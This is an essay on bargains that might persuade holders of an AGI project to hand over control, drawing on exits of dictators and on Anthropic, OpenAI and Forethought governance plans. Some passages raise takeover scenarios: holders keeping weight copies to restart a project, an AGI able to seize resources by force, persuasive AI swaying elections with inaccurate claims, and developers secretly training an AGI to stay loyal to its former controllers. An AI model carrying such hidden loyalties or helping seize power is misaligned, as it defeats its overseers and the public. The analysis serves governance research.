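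Even a large fortune was not safe from a hostile government. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a leader in the Communist youth league, went into business in the 1980s. When a senior official told him to choose between business and a party career, he chose business and became the richest man in Russia. Police arrested him in 2003, and he spent ten years in prison while a state company took over most of his oil firm.

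The state sold valuable public firms, often cheaply, and many kept receiving subsidies. The evidence that these sales enriched the buyers is much clearer than any evidence that they influenced the rulers' decision to leave. The public's loss might have been justified if the sales had secured a peaceful handover.

### Choosing what kind of stake to grant

The table compares the arrangements by features that negotiators could choose in advance.

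| Arrangement | Who received the income | Voting control | End date | Visible to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuomintang companies | The party | Full | None | Individuals held the first shares for the party |
| MEHL and MEC | The army and its leaders | Full | None | Income outside the state budget |
| SQM shares | Ponce's family | Three of eight directors | None, but SQM's lease ended in 2030 | Yes, as a listed company |
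| Copper law | The armed forces | None | None until repeal | Secret text |
| Privatized Russian firms | Managers and workers | Majority in two-thirds of firms | None | Yes, as a public programme |

A ruler worried about his own retirement will prefer shares in his own name, because an institution's money benefits whoever runs it next. A retired commander receives money from the army's companies only if his successors allow it. But an institution's income can reassure thousands of officers, some of whom could stage a coup if the handover threatened their pay. Their ability to use force also makes the army a more dangerous owner for the public than an individual shareholder.

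Non-voting shares let the old elite keep an income while others run the company. The copper law worked similarly, since the armed forces took a share of sales but did not manage Codelco. Owners of ordinary non-voting shares have to trust managers not to shrink the dividend by overpaying themselves or selling assets cheaply.

Voting shares remove that danger only if the holding is large enough. The Chinese company Tianqi owns 22 percent of SQM and elects three of its eight directors, the same number as the Ponce group, according to La Tercera (2025). Tianqi argued that the Codelco deal needed a vote of all shareholders. Chile's Supreme Court ended Tianqi's challenge in January 2026, as Diario Financiero's *Tianqi recibe portazo final de la Suprema* (2026) reports, and the deal went ahead.

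A stake that expires limits the cost to the public and gives opponents less reason to attack it, since they can wait for it to end. Payments for 20 years would outlast the average former dictator's retirement of about 16 years. They would do less for a ruler who wants to provide for his grandchildren, or for an army that expects to exist indefinitely.

Secrecy can help both sides at first, because voters might punish opponents who openly promised money to a dictator, but it makes the arrangement harder to defend later. Congress ordered the publication of the copper law only in December 2016 (Diario Oficial, *Ley Núm. 20.977*, 2016) and repealed it less than three years later. The Kuomintang could not prove how it had paid for its first shares. A published contract with a fair price and a record of the money's source would give an owner a much better case in court, though a government determined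 to take the property could still change the law.

Negotiators could also make the payments stop if the old rulers seize power again. Myanmar's conglomerates had no such condition. This condition would be hard to enforce against an army that controls the companies, so a trustee in another country would have to hold the shares or collect the income. The old rulers would then have to trust the trustee to keep paying them as long as they respected elections.

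## A successor party or company for the holders of an AGI project

Negotiators could offer the holders of an AGI project the same kind of bargain they might offer an outgoing ruler, with some income or influence that lasts as long as the holders leave control with others. Existing proposals don't involve a party of former holders. The windfall clause, an early plan for sharing AI profits, relies on donations, and the research group Forethought's plan for an international project relies on shares and a treaty. A party is still worth considering because successor parties have given old elites a route back to office, votes to block hostile laws and some legal protection, which money alone does not provide.

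### What the holders would give up

To hand over an AGI project, the holders would have to transfer its computing power and its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with both can run the system, and copying weights is far easier than training a new model. The holders would also lose the profits and their say over what the system does and for whom.

Holders who give up control might also lose legal safety. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported that OpenAI already faced several wrongful death lawsuits over ChatGPT. Holders who stay in charge decide how their company defends such cases. Once they leave, their successors could give company files to prosecutors or blame them for every past accident, as Panama's PRD blamed Noriega.

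How much each loss matters depends on the holder. Anthropic's share filing suggests that its seven co-founders care more about control than about money. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, whose figures imply that together they own roughly 10 percent of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company. But they would keep their 50.1 percent of the vote through a single Class F share, which pays nothing and which new stock cannot dilute. Anthropic's leaders have never had extra voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, so the founders would gain formal control as their models become more capable.

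Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust that would elect most of Anthropic's board has no authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

At OpenAI, control depends more on holding a board seat. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company, and the foundation's safety committee can veto safety decisions. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and a director who leaves both boards no longer has a vote.

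Some investors would lose much less. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but almost no votes. Their holders are mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google. As shareholders, they would lose little from a change of control if the new controllers kept the company profitable and respected their shares.

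### Who would vote for the holders' party

A party of former AI executives would not meet Loxton's definition, because a company is not a dictatorship. Such a party would come close only in Forethought's speculative scenario, in which the first successful project becomes a de facto world government and then gives power back.

The assets Loxton looks for in a successor party still help estimate how many votes it would win. The holders would have plenty of money. They might also have a brand, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, but people can like a product without wanting its maker to govern them. They would have no local branches or village notables. Patronage might be their best source of votes. If they had promised every citizen a yearly payment from AGI profits, people who feared losing it would have a reason to support them. But voters might also blame them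 for lost jobs or accidents.

Winning an election would restore the holders' control only if the elected government controlled the AGI. In Forethought's international project, the United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so an American election would matter far more to the holders than one anywhere else. But most American elections have a single winner, so a new party with 20 percent support everywhere would win almost nothing. The holders would probably do better by financing existing parties' candidates. Those politicians could block laws hostile to the holders, but would have no obligation to stay loyal to them.

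### Persuasive AI and fair elections

The holders might hope their AI could win the votes they lacked. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested how persuasive current systems are in four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser increased it by about 7 pence.

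The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information it can provide. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

The AI's effect faded, however, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants contacted again five to ten months later. Suppose that a party's AI talks to a tenth of the electorate, and that each point of opinion change moves their vote by a point, which is probably generous. Conversations just before polling day would add about 1.3 points to the party's share, while conversations several months earlier would add about 0.2. That could decide a close election but would not rescue a party that most people disliked. The participants were also paid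 volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes talking to the AI, and few voters would give a campaign that much time. But future systems may be more persuasive, and a party could talk to the same voters repeatedly.

Giving every party the same AI would not make the contest fair. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could decide which positions their models will argue for. If the holders still controlled the AGI, their party would resemble a ruling party that campaigns with state resources, and its victories would be poor evidence of public support.

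If the holders had really handed over the AGI, its new controllers would have this advantage instead and could use it against the holders' party. The party would then protect its founders only if the new controllers chose to keep elections fair. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests restricting a centralized project's right to buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. Such limits would protect everyone, including a party of former holders, but only if the new controllers obeyed them.

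### Profit shares, licences and foundations

A company could pay former holders without anyone having to vote for them. The simplest arrangement is a non-voting share of the profits. Anthropic's Class N shares are a working model, but they generally turn into voting shares when the owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, and negotiators would need to remove that feature.

Non-voting shares also increase the power of shareholders who can vote. Forethought's plan would give the United States 52 percent of the project's equity, other founding members 15 percent and countries that follow the rules 10 percent, and would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages. Companies could buy some of it but would get no votes. If companies bought all 23 percent and only voting equity counted, the United States would have 52/77 of the vote, or 67.5 percent, just above the two-thirds needed for major decisions.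 Forethought's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but its draft treaty omits this condition.

A cap on returns limits what the public pays. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Holders may accept a cap easily at the start because it costs them nothing unless profits are enormous, but they have most reason to remove it once it begins to limit their returns. OpenAI replaced its capped returns with ordinary shares when it restructured in October 2025.

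A licence would let former holders sell products based on the AGI while someone else controlled it. For example, Forethought suggests that many companies could adapt a single project's models and compete to sell access to them. Former holders keep a means of taking back control if the licence includes a copy of the weights, but the new controllers can cut them off if they can only connect to a system the new controllers run.

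A foundation suits holders who care more about how people use the AGI than about their own income. Its weakness is that the people who control the assets may find a way around it. Fried and Reiter, two Harvard legal scholars whose paper Gioino describes, give the example of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, these directors refused to renew the licence of its Israeli licensee. Unilever overrode them the next year, gave the licensee permanent rights and eventually spun off its ice cream business. OpenAI's nonprofit board also failed when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats.

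The table compares what each vehicle could give former holders.

| Vehicle | Return to control | Power to block | Legal protection | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | If it wins and the government controls the AGI | With enough seats | It could pass an amnesty | Little |
| Voting shares | With a majority | With a large enough stake | Payment of legal costs at most | Yes |
| Non-voting profit share | No | No | None | Yes, with or without a cap |
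| Licence | Only with a copy of the weights | No | None | Until someone revokes it |
| Foundation | By appointing directors | If it has a veto | None | Mainly for its causes |

No company can give its former directors immunity from prosecution, so holders who fear a trial would still need a law or a treaty. Governments that held an AGI project would want a different kind of protection. Forethought's plan includes a promise not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, which might reassure a government that gave up its project but would not protect a founder from a lawsuit.

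### The expected-value example with a profit share

In the earlier invented example, staying was worth 100 to a ruler who survived in office and −100 to one removed by opponents. The same values can apply to holders who keep or lose control of an AGI project. The table replaces the party with a profit share, also with invented numbers.

| What the new controllers do | Chance | Value to the holders | Chance × value |
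|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the full share | 60% | 70 | 42 |
| Pay much less than they promised | 25% | 20 | 5 |
| Cancel the share and prosecute | 15% | −60 | −9 |
| Expected value of leaving | | | 38 |

Staying is worth 38 if the chance of keeping control is 69 percent. Holders should take the profit share if their chance is lower than that and stay if it is higher.

Investors, governments or rivals might be able to remove the holders today, but perhaps not after the holders have built an AGI that can defend their position. If the holders' chance of keeping control reached 100 percent, staying would be worth 100, while even a guaranteed payment of the full share would be worth only 70. A larger share would not solve this, because holders in complete control could already pay themselves anything their successors might promise, and they would keep their say as well.

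The one exception is that giving up control may make the whole project valuable enough that a smaller share of it is worth more. Suppose the holders would earn 100 alone, but 200 if other countries trusted the project enough to open their markets to it. A 60 percent share after a handover would then be worth 120. This works only if the holders still need something from other people. If their AGI could design its own chips, run its own factories and take what it needed by force, they would gain little from anyone's cooperation, and no successor vehicle could make it in their interest to leave.

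### Why the terms would have to come before success

The holders may accept limits more readily before anyone knows which project will win. Suppose three equally matched projects are competing and only one can succeed. Winning is worth 100, and losing is worth −20 because the winner can treat the losers as it likes. Each project's expected value is 20. An agreement that gave the winner 50 and each loser 25 would raise that to about 33, so all three should sign it.

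Once one project has succeeded, its holders could take 100 instead of the 50 they promised to accept. The agreement therefore has to make backing out impossible before any project succeeds. It also has to be signed before there is a clear favourite, because with these numbers a project that put its own chance of success above about 47 percent would refuse.

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) used similar timing. It proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. A report by the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research centre at Oxford, suggested a threshold of at least 1 percent of the world's economic output, which is now more than a trillion dollars a year. A company that thinks such profits unlikely gives up little by signing. The Future of Life Institute later described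 a Windfall Trust, a fund in which everyone on earth would have a share. But these plans deal only with money, so a company could make every promised donation and still keep complete control of its AGI.

Companies can also renegotiate early promises as success approaches. Under an agreement dating from 2019, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its various wordings until it apparently ended in April 2026. OpenAI's profit caps had ended the year before, and neither term lasted long enough to do what its designers intended.

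Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications system, is a more encouraging example. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how the United States accepted a loss of control over a technology it dominated. Under interim agreements signed in 1964, the United States had 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5 percent. COMSAT, a private company created by the American government, managed the system. But the United States had promised to negotiate permanent terms later. Those terms took effect in 1973, capped its votes at 40 percent and ended COMSAT's role as manager after a transition period.

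The American government expected this loss of influence when it signed. It valued a quick success in the space race and control over the early technical choices more than later influence. Imposing a system alone would have won it less goodwill in developing countries, and it needed other countries to build or allow the ground stations. The government also expected its technical lead to shrink, which would strengthen its partners' bargaining position anyway. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade over AGI if its lead is growing.

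That possibility is a problem for Forethought's draft treaty, which also starts with interim terms. Permanent ones would follow within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's delay helped the weaker members, because everyone expected them to catch up. A delay until after AGI could help the strongest member instead, since it might no longer need the others when the talks began. The treaty would have to settle the limits on control at the start and leave only less important matters for later. (Forethought describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.)

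### Other motives and outside pressure

The calculation assumes that the holders want to keep as much money and power as they can, but some may not. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their equity. Others might fear making irreversible decisions alone, want future generations to think well of them, or believe that nobody should have so much power. A holder with such motives might leave for much less than 100.

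But people's motives are a weak basis for a long-term agreement, because the current holders may change their minds and their successors may want different things. Fried does not expect the present directors of OpenAI's foundation to do anything drastic, but he similarly argues that a structure has to work under people "who are not as congenial". Generosity with money is also poor evidence of a willingness to give up control. Anthropic's founders would keep 50.1 percent of the vote after giving most of their shares away, so a larger profit share would probably not tempt them to leave. They might respond better to a permanent veto over a few dangerous uses of the AGI.

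Outside pressure gives even selfish holders a reason to negotiate. Anthropic depends heavily on other companies for its computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's filing listed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Suppliers that large could cause serious trouble for a company that seized too much power. Countries have similar leverage, since Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that produce them. Forethought suggests that countries in the supply chain could threaten to withhold such equipment from a project that the United States ran alone. They could also close their markets to its products.

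Employees can also apply pressure, although OpenAI's employees used theirs in 2023 to bring the chief executive back. But all these groups have leverage only while the project needs them. An AGI that could do the researchers' work would greatly weaken their threat to resign, and this would probably happen well before AGI could replace a foreign chip factory. People outside the project should therefore use their leverage early to obtain limits that will still work after that leverage is gone.

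### Checks for a proposed vehicle

Anyone judging a proposed vehicle should first find out who would hold the model weights and the computing power. Former holders who kept a copy of the weights and had access to enough computing power could restart the project. Myanmar's army similarly kept the means to retake power. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among nine founding countries, six of which would have to agree to unlock them. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches to shut down the data centres. Forethought is unsure whether dividing the weights is technically feasible. A working model also needs its weights in usable form, so someone with access to the machines might still copy them, and shutting down the data centres would not recover the copy.

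The terms also need someone who can enforce them against the strongest party. OpenAI's restructuring gave this role partly to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over the change. One requires the company's directors to consider only its mission in decisions about safety and security. A state official is a better enforcer than a board that the company's executives helped choose, but Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. A government that held the AGI itself would need an enforcer outside its own borders. Forethought says it has seen no plan that comes close to stopping a centralized project from ignoring its checks once it had become extremely powerful.

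The terms also need suitable end dates. Anthropic's Class F share would disappear if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remained in the company that holds it, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Founders could therefore keep control for decades without agreeing to a handover. An exit agreement could end payments to former holders after a fixed period, but the ban on retaking control should continue after the payments stop. If any term depends on the arrival of AGI, someone other than the holders should decide when it has arrived. Forethought's draft treaty would leave that decision to a committee of experts if necessary.

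Finally, outsiders must be able to check whether everyone is following the terms. Anthropic's filing made its share structure public, but the agreement that governs its trust was still unpublished in early October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) could therefore only presume that the agreement let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Auditors also need enough technical knowledge to recognize a violation. Competing AGI projects have that knowledge and a motive to expose each other, which is one reason Forethought tentatively opposes merging them.

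Auditors would have to examine the AGI as well as the contracts. Developers could secretly train it to keep serving the people who controlled it, even after those people had handed over the weights, the computers and every share.
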